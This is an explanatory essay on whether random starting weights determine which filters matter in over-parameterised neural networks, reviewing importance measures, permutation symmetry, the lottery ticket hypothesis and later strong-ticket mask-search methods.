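# Does random initialisation decide which filters matter in an over-parameterised network?

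## Filters, random starting weights, and what it means for a filter to matter

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. The starting weights are usually chosen at random. Most networks have far more weights than their task requires, and after training a small part of the network often accounts for most of its performance. The research literature contains several versions of the claim that the random starting weights, rather than prior knowledge of the task, determine which part that will be.

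A filter is one hidden unit together with its incoming weights w. It multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is written max(0, w·x + b). The cut-off at zero is called the ReLU and is the most common choice among several. In a convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, the weights form a small array, often 3 × 3 pixels, which the layer applies at every position of the image. An array with negative weights on its left and positive weights on its right responds where the image goes from dark to bright. In a fully connected layer, a filter takes the whole input at once and is called a neuron. In both kinds of layer, outgoing weights set how much the filter's response counts in the next layer.

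A network with one hidden layer and one output computes a sum over its filters, f(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where aⱼ is the outgoing weight of filter j. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, and much of what follows depends on this.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, call a network over-parameterised if function-preserving changes to its weights can turn it into a narrower network that computes exactly the same thing. Practitioners use the term more loosely to mean that a network could lose many filters with little harm, which is often true. For example, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, removed 30% of the parameters of ResNet-101, a large image classifier, and lost 0.02 percentage points of accuracy on the ImageNet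 benchmark.

One reason to build in the surplus is that narrow networks can be hard to train. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, trained networks with two equal hidden layers on images of handwritten symbols. Below about 300 units per layer, training went well for a while, but then the loss (the error score that training reduces) rose sharply and never came back down. Wider networks stayed stable. The 300-unit figure is specific to that architecture and dataset, but the result shows that extra width can help during training even if the finished function may not need it.

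A random number generator produces the starting weights, or initialisation. The seed is the number that fixes the generator's output, so the same seed gives the same starting weights. A common recipe, which Jesus and colleagues also used, draws every weight between two layers of m and n units evenly from the range −√(6/(m+n)) to +√(6/(m+n)). For two layers of 512 units, the range is roughly −0.077 to 0.077. The range depends only on the size of the layers, not on the task, the data or the filter's position in its layer.

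A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight or filter, that marks which to remove and which to keep. Those kept form a subnetwork. Jesus and colleagues used a mask to stamp the letter "a" onto the starting weights between two 512-unit layers, setting every weight outside the letter to zero. They then trained the network as usual, with all weights free to change. After 1,000 passes through the data, the letter was still plainly visible, and the network had reached about the same loss as unmarked ones. So in a wide network, the starting weights leave a lasting trace in the trained weights. It is harder to say whether they also determine which filters matter, partly because "matter" has several meanings.

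### Measuring whether a filter matters

The measure of a filter's importance that takes the least compute is the length of its weight vector, with short filters counted as unimportant. A more direct measure is how much the network's loss on data changes when the filter is set to zero. Molchanov and colleagues define importance as the square of that change, so a filter whose removal lowers the loss also counts as important. Trained networks do contain such filters.

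For ReLU filters it is easy to see why size and removal can disagree. Multiply a filter's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The network computes exactly what it did before and removal costs exactly what it did before, yet the filter is now ten times as large. Or take a filter with huge incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, which contributes nothing at all. How far apart the measures drift in real networks is an empirical matter. Molchanov and colleagues ranked filters by size and by measured loss change, and computed the rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones:

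| Network | All layers ranked together | Ranked within each layer, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.587 | 0.651 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.300 | 0.737 |

Within a layer, which is where the question about starting weights mostly arises, size is a fair guide and not a reliable one.

The match looks worse for single weights. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% whose individual removal hurt accuracy most. The two sets shared at most about a quarter of their members, compared with the tenth expected from unrelated rankings. Removing one weight from a large network barely changes its accuracy, so some of that mismatch is probably noise. They also deleted blocks of weights and retrained the rest. The ResNets they tested recovered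 from losing any 10% block except the one containing the largest weights, and within that block the permanent damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. A weight can therefore be important to the network as it stands but replaceable once training resumes.

Filters also do not contribute independently. *OrthoReg* (2020) points out that responses within a layer correlate strongly, so adding up the importance of individual filters misjudges the importance of a group. If two filters are copies of each other, removing one may do little damage even when removing both would do a lot. Shapley values, from game theory, account for this by averaging a filter's contribution over many sets of other filters. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values, out of 17,216 in the image classifier Inception-v3, cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing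 the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it.

Different measures can also agree. Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, scored filters with Shapley values and with a quite different probabilistic method and got similar results, which they take as a sign that some filters really are more important than others. That seems right for extreme cases like the twenty filters in Inception-v3. Further down the ranking, anyone who says that a filter "won" needs to specify the measure.

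### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that the starting weights decide which filters matter could mean that they decide which function the network learns, which features it uses to compute that function, or which filters hold those features. A feature is a pattern in the input that a filter responds to, such as a vertical edge. The starting weights can decide some of these three things but not others.

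Two training runs that reach the same accuracy, or even the same function, may not use the same features. Theiss and colleagues show this on a toy task called XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starts gave them six different two-neuron networks that solve it. The six fall into two families that agree on the task but compute different functions elsewhere, and the internal responses of one family are almost uncorrelated with those of the other. Two wider networks can compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated internal responses, or different functions with almost the same responses.

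The step from features to filters is even looser. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that independent runs often learn essentially the same set of features in a layer and differ mainly in which neuron holds each one. If that is the only difference, the random starting weights have a real but uninteresting effect. Their effect is much larger if they also influence which features the layer learns at all.

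"Prior knowledge" is an equally broad term. It can mean a hand-designed architecture such as convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. That assumption applies equally to every filter in the layer, so it shapes what filters can learn without favouring one of them. Prior knowledge can also mean hand-designed filters, where an engineer writes an edge detector into a particular slot, and then it does determine which filter matters. Or it can mean pretrained weights from earlier training on other data. These filters already differ in useful ways before the new training begins, though the earlier training itself usually began from random numbers. The claim that "chance and not prior knowledge" decides which filters matter is therefore close to trivial for a standard convolutional architecture and false for a hand-written filter,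 while for pretrained weights it has to be tested.

### The symmetry argument

One argument about networks that start from random weights relies on permutation symmetry and needs no experiment. If we reorder a layer's filters and their outgoing weights in the same way, the network still computes the same function.

Take two inputs and two filters without biases. Filter A starts at (0.3, 0.1) and filter B at (0.1, 0.3), both with an outgoing weight of 1. The first training example is x = (1, 0) with target 1. A responds with 0.3 and B with 0.1, so the output is 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent makes two kinds of change:

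- An incoming weight moves by step size × error × outgoing weight × input. The first weight of each filter rises by 0.06, so A becomes (0.36, 0.1) and B becomes (0.16, 0.3).
- An outgoing weight moves by step size × error × the filter's response. A's rises to 1.018 and B's to 1.006.

Filter A responded more strongly to this example, so its outgoing weight grew more. That weight will multiply the filter's next update, so A's small lead has begun to reinforce itself.

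If A instead starts at (0.1, 0.3) and B at (0.3, 0.1), the same example produces the same numbers as above, but with A's and B's exchanged. This is because a filter's update depends on its own weights, the input and the shared error, not on its position. Exchanging the filters before a step therefore has the same effect as exchanging them after it. The same holds over any number of steps, so if the data order stays the same, exchanging the starting weights also exchanges the filters' final roles.

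Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*. For a training procedure T, starting weights w and a relabelling P of the hidden units, T(Pw) = P T(w), so relabelling the units before training gives the same result as relabelling them afterwards. This holds for plain gradient descent. It also holds for SGD and Adam, provided that neither the loss on each batch nor the stopping rule depends on the labelling, the optimiser's running averages start at zero, and interchangeable weights share the same settings. The usual random initialisations don't depend on the labelling either, since giving filter A the weights (0.3, 0.1) and filter B the weights (0.1, 0.3) is exactly as likely as the reverse. Together, these two facts mean that, before the starting weights are drawn, each of 64 filters in such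 a layer has the same 1 in 64 chance of becoming the most important one.

Filters that start identical are the limiting case. Suppose A and B both begin at (0.3, 0.1) with outgoing weights of 1. On the same first example, the output is 0.6, both filters move to (0.34, 0.1), and both outgoing weights move to 1.012. Swapping A and B at the start would change nothing, so they receive equal updates at every step and stay identical. This requires their outgoing weights to match as well. If those had been 1 and 0.5, the first incoming weights would have risen by 0.055 and 0.0275, and the filters would have differed after the first step.

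So under these conditions, only the starting weights can distinguish one filter from another. Data order can still affect which starting difference leads to the larger outgoing weight. Suppose we add a second example, x = (0, 1), again with target 1, to the earlier case where A starts at (0.3, 0.1) and B at (0.1, 0.3). With (1, 0) first and (0, 1) second, the outgoing weights finish at 1.02396 for A and 1.02389 for B. If the order is reversed, B finishes ahead by the same margin. But data order cannot separate filters that start out identical, because every batch affects them in the same way. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that if a hidden layer's weights all start at the same constant, training on random batches will never make its units differ, but dropout will.

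Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, is the best-known exception. If it silences A and spares B for one step, the two part ways, whatever their starting weights. Rounding error is a less obvious one. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the last digits of the result vary with it. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, measured how little it takes. They built a convolutional network whose features all start out identical, with almost every weight at zero, and trained it on the CIFAR-10 image set:

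| Start | Source of asymmetry during training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | None (fully deterministic) | 24.79% |
| Zeros | Rounding differences on the processor | 95.37% |
| Zeros | 1% dropout | 95.46% |
| Random | Not needed | 95.40% |

Runs with the zero start lagged a few epochs behind, and on some hardware they stayed at 10% accuracy for an unpredictable time before improving. Still, good accuracy evidently requires only some asymmetry, which need not come from random starting weights. In two of those rows, chance still determined which filter took which role, but it acted later and came from another source. With an ordinary random start, the filters already differ by far more than a rounding error, so the noise isn't needed to separate them, though it may still affect the outcome between filters that are closely matched.

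The last exception, studied by Bürgin and colleagues, is a layer in which the designer freezes some weights at values that differ from neuron to neuron. One neuron may then be able to represent a feature with small weights while its neighbour needs larger ones, and training can settle on the same assignment of features to neurons run after run. The architecture of such a layer distinguishes between filters, which that of a standard layer never does.

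None of this explains how the starting weights determine which filters matter. A result can depend entirely on its starting numbers and still be impossible to predict without running the whole process. Jesus and colleagues offer a more hopeful hypothesis: some weights happen to begin slightly better suited to a feature, training favours them a little at each step, and these small advantages add up. This resembles the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. Their evidence is that weights that started large tended to grow larger, while most weights hardly moved. That fits the hypothesis but falls well short of proving it, and it concerns single weights, not filters. If they are right, something measurable in a filter before training should predict its rank afterwards better than chance.

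## The view that lucky starting weights pick the winning subnetwork

By 2018, engineers knew they could often delete 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. They also believed that a network built at the smaller size from the start would train worse. A small network could evidently represent the function but had trouble learning it. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a small network needs lucky starting weights to learn well, and that a large network is more likely to contain a subnetwork with such weights because it contains so many subnetworks.

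The smallest example is the XOR task, which a network with two hidden units can compute. Over 1,000 random starts, two-unit networks found the correct boundary between the two classes 49.1% of the time and reached zero loss 17.6% of the time. For ten-unit networks, the rates were 98.5% and 92.9%, respectively.

Simple arithmetic makes the lottery view plausible. Ten units split into five separate pairs, each with its own independent starting weights. If a pair finds the boundary alone with probability 0.491, the chance that at least one of the five would do so is 1 − 0.509⁵, or about 97%. The same calculation for zero loss gives 62%, and ten units also contain 40 other, overlapping pairs. Much of the later argument concerns an assumption in this calculation, that a pair which would succeed alone also succeeds alongside the other eight units.

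Frankle and Carbin then looked for the lucky pair. They trained ten-unit networks, removed the two units with the smallest weights (by the product of incoming and outgoing size), reset the remaining units to their starting weights, and repeated this until two units remained. Of the ten-unit networks that had reached zero loss, 84.9% yielded a pair that also reached zero loss when trained alone, almost five times the rate for a random pair. They removed whole filters only on the XOR task, and removed single weights in their larger experiments.

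### The hypothesis and the procedure

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can be trained alone, from the same starting weights, to at least the same test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. A mask defines the subnetwork by setting all other weights to zero, where they stay throughout training. For both networks, the step count and test accuracy are taken at the point in training where the loss on held-out validation data is lowest.

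Nothing in this definition requires the masked network to perform well before training. It only has to train well. The hypothesis also concerns existence, and a network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, so the practical problem is to find a good one. Frankle and Carbin's method, iterative magnitude pruning, works as follows:

1. Draw the starting weights θ₀ at random and keep a copy.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
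3. In each layer, remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Put every surviving weight back to its value in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when it is small enough.

After n rounds, a layer keeps a share of 0.8ⁿ. Frankle and Carbin's main test network, LeNet-300-100, has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and 10 outputs, which makes 266,200 weights without biases. They pruned its small output layer at only 10% per round, so the share for the whole network is slightly above 0.8ⁿ:

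| Rounds | 0.8ⁿ | Share of the whole network kept | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 213,100 |
| 3 | 51.2% | 51.3% | 136,500 |
| 7 | 21.0% | 21.1% | 56,100 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 10.8% | 28,800 |
| 15 | 3.5% | 3.6% | 9,500 |
| 16 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 7,700 |

Every round requires a full training run, so a ticket with 3.6% of the weights takes fifteen runs to find and a sixteenth to test. Frankle and Carbin tried two shortcuts, and both produced worse tickets. When they removed 40% or more of the remaining weights per round, accuracy fell sooner as the network shrank. The same happened when they kept the trained weights between rounds and reset them to their initial values only once, at the end.

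### The experiments on digits and photographs

Frankle and Carbin trained LeNet-300-100 to classify small greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They used 55,000 images and 50,000 training steps, and measured learning speed by the step at which validation loss was lowest. A winning ticket with 21.1% of the full network's weights learned faster than the full network and reached a higher test accuracy. With 3.6% of the weights, it performed about as well as the full network, and it performed worse only at 2.9%. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a different optimiser, tickets 91% smaller than the full network converged 39% faster on average.

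A small network might do this well for reasons unrelated to its starting weights. To check, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask and redrew the weights from the original distribution, which gave a network with the same size and wiring as the ticket. Its accuracy fell below the full network's when 21.1% of the weights remained. The original starting weights therefore allowed nine more rounds of pruning, from about 56,000 weights to about 7,700. This is the central evidence for the lottery view.

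They also tried random masks with the same number of weights. On MNIST, tickets with redrawn starting weights beat these, so the mask helped even without its original weights. This is probably because the digits sit in the middle of the image and a good mask drops connections to the empty edges. In their convolutional networks, which apply each filter across the whole image, redrawn tickets did no better than random masks.

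Those networks, called Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 after their number of convolutional layers, learned CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The gains from pruning were larger than on MNIST. These are validation results from the runs in which Frankle and Carbin chose the learning rates:

| Network | Accuracy of full network | Accuracy of ticket (weights kept) | Speed-up in learning (weights kept) |
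|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 67.6% | 70.9% (3%) | 4.8 times (8.8%) |
| Conv-4 | 74.9% | 78.6% (5.4%) | 4.3 times (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 79.1% | 81.5% (9.3%) | 2.6 times (11.9%) |

The method worked less well on networks closer to those in practical use. On VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate of 0.1, and the pruned networks did no better than ones with redrawn starting weights. When they raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps, they did find tickets, and these matched the full network with as little as 1.5% of its weights. On a small ResNet, they found no tickets at the original learning rate with any setting they tried.

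These results date from 2018 and concern small image tasks, and later results differ for some networks. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that redrawn weights did about as well as the original ones in two of its architectures.

In larger networks, the procedure generally needs rewinding, or resetting the kept weights to their values from early in training. On its MIT CSAIL project page, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin's own group had by April 2020 described winning tickets as present at initialisation only in small networks.

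### What could be lucky about the weights

Frankle and Carbin found on MNIST that, during the training of the full network, the weights that later made up the winning ticket moved further than the rest, mostly away from zero. This contradicts the simple explanation that a ticket's weights start close to their final values and need little training. Some of the difference comes from the pruning method, though, because it keeps the weights that end up large, and a weight that has moved a long way from zero is more likely to be among them.

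The size of the starting weights doesn't explain the advantage either. In most layers the surviving weights tended to start large, but networks whose small weights were deleted before training did worse than redrawn tickets. Frankle and Carbin also redrew the weights from the distribution of the survivors' starting values, which helped very little. So the advantage seems to depend on which connection gets which starting value. Yet tickets still beat redrawn ones even after Frankle and Carbin added random noise with three times the spread of the original draw.

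*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) offers a more concrete candidate for what makes starting weights lucky, based on a toy network whose features researchers can read off the weights as short codes. At the start, codes with a single defect occupied 37% of positions in both the tickets and random sparse networks. Of the positions where a code eventually formed, 69.3% had started with a single-defect code in the tickets, compared with 54.6% in the random networks. The tickets' masks had kept connections that were already nearly right for the feature they ended up carrying. The toy result does not establish whether closeness to a feature also decides the outcome in ordinary networks.

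The winning tickets found on MNIST are mostly selections of connections within filters, rather than a direct choice of a few winning filters. Pruning thinned out the incoming weights of all hidden units about evenly. With 3.6% of weights remaining, a typical unit in the first hidden layer still had around 28 of its 784 incoming weights, and few units had lost all of them. Outgoing weights were less even, and with the Adam optimiser some units kept far more of them than others. Frankle and Carbin read this as a sign that some features are much more useful.

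### The mask comes from the end of training

The starting weights come from a random draw, but the mask that selects the subnetwork comes from up to sixteen rounds of training on the data. The word "lucky" obscures this because it suggests that the winner was settled before training began. Frankle and Carbin acknowledged the role of training and suggested that the structure of a ticket is customised to its task. That information comes from training, so it is neither prior knowledge nor luck in the draw.

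A mask that keeps 3.6% of 266,200 weights can hold up to about 60,000 bits of information, or six bits for every weight kept. In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) argue that a mask learned from data should count as extra parameters. Their effective parameter count adds the number of kept weights to the mutual information between mask and data, which measures how much the data determined the mask. By that count, a ticket is much larger than it looks. The 60,000 bits are only an upper limit on the mutual information, because the seed also shapes the mask, and their theorem covers only networks that fit noisy data smoothly. Still, their argument would explain why tickets exist yet are so hard to find without training the full network.

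The procedure derives the mask from one set of starting weights, and the redrawing control replaces those weights but keeps the mask. The redrawn network does worse, which shows that the mask suits the original weights, but not that those weights were better than other random weights. A second seed, taken through all the rounds of pruning, would normally produce its own winning ticket, with a mask fitted to its own starting weights. A defender of the lottery view can reply that a large network holds so many subnetworks that every seed includes some winners. That may be so, but the redrawn network would do worse whether the original weights were lucky or the mask was merely fitted to them.

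Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found evidence for the made-to-measure reading. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 reduced to 20% of its weights, retrained tickets ended at a distance of 39 from the trained, pruned network that had supplied the mask, while networks with redrawn starting weights ended at 216. The tickets disagreed with that network on 9.4% of test images and the redrawn networks on 20.3%. Even networks trained and pruned from other seeds disagreed with it on 16.2%. So the tickets had largely relearned that network's solution. The tickets in this experiment started from weights taken at about the sixth pass through the data, but a smaller network on MNIST, reset to its true starting weights, behaved the same way.

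Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, describe the mask's role geometrically. The mask fixes most weights at zero, which confines training to a thin slice of the space of all possible weights. When pruning succeeds, the slice still passes through the region of good solutions around the network from the previous round, and training returns to that region. When pruning goes too far, the slice misses it. On this account, starting weights matter because training can get from them to a solution that an earlier round already found.

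### From the hypothesis to the conjecture

In the first version of their paper, Frankle and Carbin claimed that a large network trains successfully because one of its subnetworks had a lucky start. In the final version, their hypothesis is only that winning tickets exist. The causal claim became a separate conjecture, that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". They state that they did not test this conjecture.

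The hypothesis can be true and the conjecture false, because a subnetwork inside a full network doesn't train as it would alone. In the earlier example where filter A responds with 0.3 and filter B with 0.1, the error is 0.6 and A's first weight rises by 0.06. If we mask out B, the error is 0.7 and A's first weight rises by 0.07. The gap is small after one step, but a real network takes thousands of steps, with many thousands of other weights contributing to the error. A might therefore learn only half the task alongside B, even if it could learn all of it alone.

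The XOR runs weakly suggest this. In about 15% of the ten-unit networks that reached zero loss, pruning to two units did not leave a pair that could reach zero loss alone. Perhaps the pruning rule missed a good pair, or perhaps those networks relied on more than two units working together. Pruning to four units instead almost eliminated these failures.

If lucky starting weights pick the winning subnetwork, a larger network should contain better tickets because it holds more of them. Frankle and Carbin compared MNIST networks of several sizes, pruned to the same number of weights. Tickets from larger networks were more accurate but learned hardly any faster. With further pruning, tickets from networks of every size fell back to the full network's accuracy at roughly 9,000 to 15,000 weights. Frankle and Carbin point out that the extra accuracy may not come from luckier starting weights, because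 a larger network also has more units left after pruning, which allows connection patterns that a smaller network cannot have.

The finding that tickets relearn an earlier solution gives the conjecture some support, because it means a subnetwork trained alone can end up close to the solution it reached within the full network. This support weakens over many rounds. Paul and colleagues found that error did not rise along the straight line between the solutions from one successful round and the next. On ImageNet, however, it did rise along the line between the first and last solutions. A ticket from a late round may therefore differ a good deal from anything the full network learned in its first training run.

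### How the claim grew in retelling

AI safety researchers discussing the hypothesis and the conjecture online have often treated them as one claim and added another. Kokotajlo (2020) asked on the AI Alignment Forum, *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, and summarised the lottery ticket hypothesis as the claim that a random network contains a subnetwork "already decent at the task", which training reinforces while it dampens the others. Frankle and Carbin had claimed only that the subnetwork trains well.

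Daniel Filan objected in the comments. Kokotajlo had reasoned that researchers find the starting ticket by winding back the trained one, so the two must be the same. Otherwise, training would have to destroy the first ticket and build a new one in the same spot. Filan replied that he expected this to happen, since the other weights keep influencing the ticket's weights throughout training. He also pointed out that the wound-back ticket in the original experiments performs badly until someone trains it. Kokotajlo accepted the point and added a note to the question saying that the summary went beyond the evidence.

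The summary stayed in use after it was corrected. Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, repeated it as an apt description, though only to argue that its strongest form was implausible. Flint (2021), in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, separated the hypothesis from the conjecture but chose to call the conjecture the "hypothesis", as many others already did. The LessWrong wiki entry *lottery ticket hypothesis* defines it as the claim that networks get most of their performance from subnetworks that approximate the final result before training. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a milder version, likening practical training to identifying a subnetwork that already exists, while noting that this is an observed regularity and not a theorem.

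A thought experiment from the discussion under Wentworth's post shows what is wrong with the stretched version of this view, which says that the untrained network already contains the finished circuit. Imagine a network with many parallel connections between every two units, their weights spaced in powers of two. By deleting the right connections, we can leave any total weight we like between any two units, and so build any circuit of that size. It would be odd to say that the original network already contained a dog detector, because our choice of deletions created it. Filan noted that some later researchers do find subnetworks that perform well without any training of their weights, but they do so by searching for a mask rather than by rewinding a trained network.

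## The view that random weights already contain the trained function

A strong winning ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that performs well without any training of its weights. This idea goes much further than Frankle and Carbin's, whose tickets only have to train well. It implies that a large random network already contains a good solution, which we can obtain just by removing everything else. Researchers have been finding such subnetworks since 2019 and have proved that almost every sufficiently wide random network contains them. It is less clear whether these results explain anything about ordinary training.

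### Masks that make an untrained network work

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) noticed the effect while analysing Frankle and Carbin's procedure in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They trained LeNet-300-100 on MNIST, kept the largest final weights, reset them to their starting values and tested the network without retraining it. It classified nearly 40% of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for an untrained network, which is chance level. A reset ticket can therefore do much better than chance, although Filan was right that it performs badly compared with a trained network.

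Zhou and colleagues called a mask with this effect a supermask. They found better ones by keeping only weights that finished training large and with the same sign they had started with. Both rules take the mask from a trained network, so they next trained the mask itself and left the weights frozen. Each weight has an adjustable number that sets its probability of being active. At every step, the method randomly selects the active weights using these probabilities, then adjusts the numbers by gradient descent. Enlarging the active weights to make up for the missing ones also helped, for example by doubling them when half of a layer was active.

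| Network and dataset | Mask from a trained network | Trained mask | Trained mask, weights enlarged | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

On MNIST, the best masked random network did as well as a trained one. On CIFAR-10, it came within two to four percentage points.

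### Edge-popup and the ImageNet result

A fresh random mask at every step makes the search noisy, because a large network will practically never use the same subnetwork twice. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the random draw with a ranking. Their algorithm, edge-popup, works as follows:

1. Draw the weights at random, freeze them, and give each one a score.
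2. In each layer, use only the k% of weights with the highest scores, and treat the rest as zero.
3. Run a batch of training examples through this subnetwork and compute the loss L.
4. Update the score s of every weight w, including the unused ones, by s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z. Here α is the step size, Z is the output of the unit where the connection starts, and I is the total input to the unit where it ends.
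5. Go back to step 2, and keep the last mask when training ends.

Suppose a unit's input is too low, with ∂L/∂I = −0.6, and that Z = 1 and α = 0.1. An unused connection with weight 0.5 would have raised the input, so its score rises by 0.03, while the score of a connection in use with weight −0.5 falls by 0.03. If this continues for several batches, the first connection's score overtakes the second's and the first connection pops up in the subnetwork, which explains the algorithm's name.

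Edge-popup updates the scores with an approximate gradient. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient is almost always zero. Edge-popup therefore skips the ranking step when it computes gradients. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when an update swaps one connection for another, the loss on the current batch still falls, provided the loss is smooth enough and the change is small enough.

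They then tried edge-popup on ImageNet, keeping 30% of the weights:

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, masked, equal sizes with random signs | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, masked, normal distribution | 20.6 million | 67.95% |

The best masked network matched the accuracy of a trained network of about its own size, but was almost five points less accurate than the trained version of the network it came from. Within each of its layers, all the weights had the same magnitude and only their signs were random. When Ramanujan and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution instead, accuracy fell by more than five points.

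On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest when half the weights are kept. When all of them are kept, there is nothing to choose and the output is random. Wider networks also did better with the same number of kept weights, so the gain must come from having more weights to choose from.

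### Search methods from 2025 and 2026

Edge-popup requires the user to choose in advance what share of each layer's weights to keep. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can greatly affect accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% with different settings. The paper adds a second set of dummy scores that belong to no weights. Real and dummy scores compete for a fixed number of places, so the share of real weights adjusts during the search. This method reached 80.1% accuracy, with a standard deviation below 0.2 percentage points across random draws. The gain seems to be mostly in reliability. In one comparison where both methods ended up keeping 10% of the weights, the new method scored 78.0% and edge-popup 77.7%.

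Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, found much smaller subnetworks than edge-popup did. They gave every frozen weight a gate that could take values between 0 and 1 during the search, and they penalised open gates. On CIFAR-10, a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy with 9.5% of its weights, while edge-popup needed 50% for the same accuracy. The method also works on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, though less well. Swin-T, a transformer for images, reached 80% using half of its random weights, compared with 87.26% after full training.

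In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) ran edge-popup on randomly initialised versions of the language model GPT-2. The masked models approached the loss of trained ones once the starting weights in one part of each layer were about 2.8 times their usual size.

The search for a mask does not require gradients. In *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms*, Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues (2025) kept a population of 100 masks, combined the better ones, flipped random entries and retained the best. On two-class toy problems, this method beat edge-popup and sometimes matched ordinary training. It became less effective as the number of classes grew, at least when the search selected directly for accuracy.

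Schönberger and colleagues tested edge-popup on a task with two concentric rings of points. It never did better than guessing when the weights came from either of the distributions that Ramanujan and colleagues had favoured, but it worked when weights and biases were drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Schönberger and colleagues do not identify the cause, but missing biases would explain the failure. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling the input doubles every output, so all points in the same direction from the centre get the same label and no mask can separate the inner ring from the outer one.

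### Why good subnetworks must exist

Ramanujan and colleagues argue informally that a random network with enough subnetworks is likely to contain a good one. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of being good, the probability that none is good is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. However, subnetworks share weights, so their chances are not independent, and the argument does not show how wide the network has to be.

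Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof, for masks that remove single weights. (They also show that, with one hidden layer, removing entire neurons is only as powerful as training the output weights alone.) They take any target network, such as a trained one, and look for a copy of it inside a random network. In simplified form, they look for one random weight close to each target weight. If the target weight is 0.37 and the random weights are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, about one draw in 100 lands within 0.01 of the target. We therefore need roughly 100 candidates, or roughly 1/ε for an error of ε.

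Doing this for a whole network requires, in the general case, a random network that is wider than the target by a factor that grows with the fourth power of the target's width. For a target 100 units wide, the fourth power alone is 100 million.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, showed that the random network can be far smaller if several of its weights can add up to one target weight. For example, with a target of 0.37 and random weights of 0.52, −0.31, 0.18, −0.77 and 0.90, the closest single weight is 0.52, which misses by 0.15. Adding 0.52, −0.31 and 0.18 gives 0.39, which misses by only 0.02, the smallest error of any of the 32 possible subsets.

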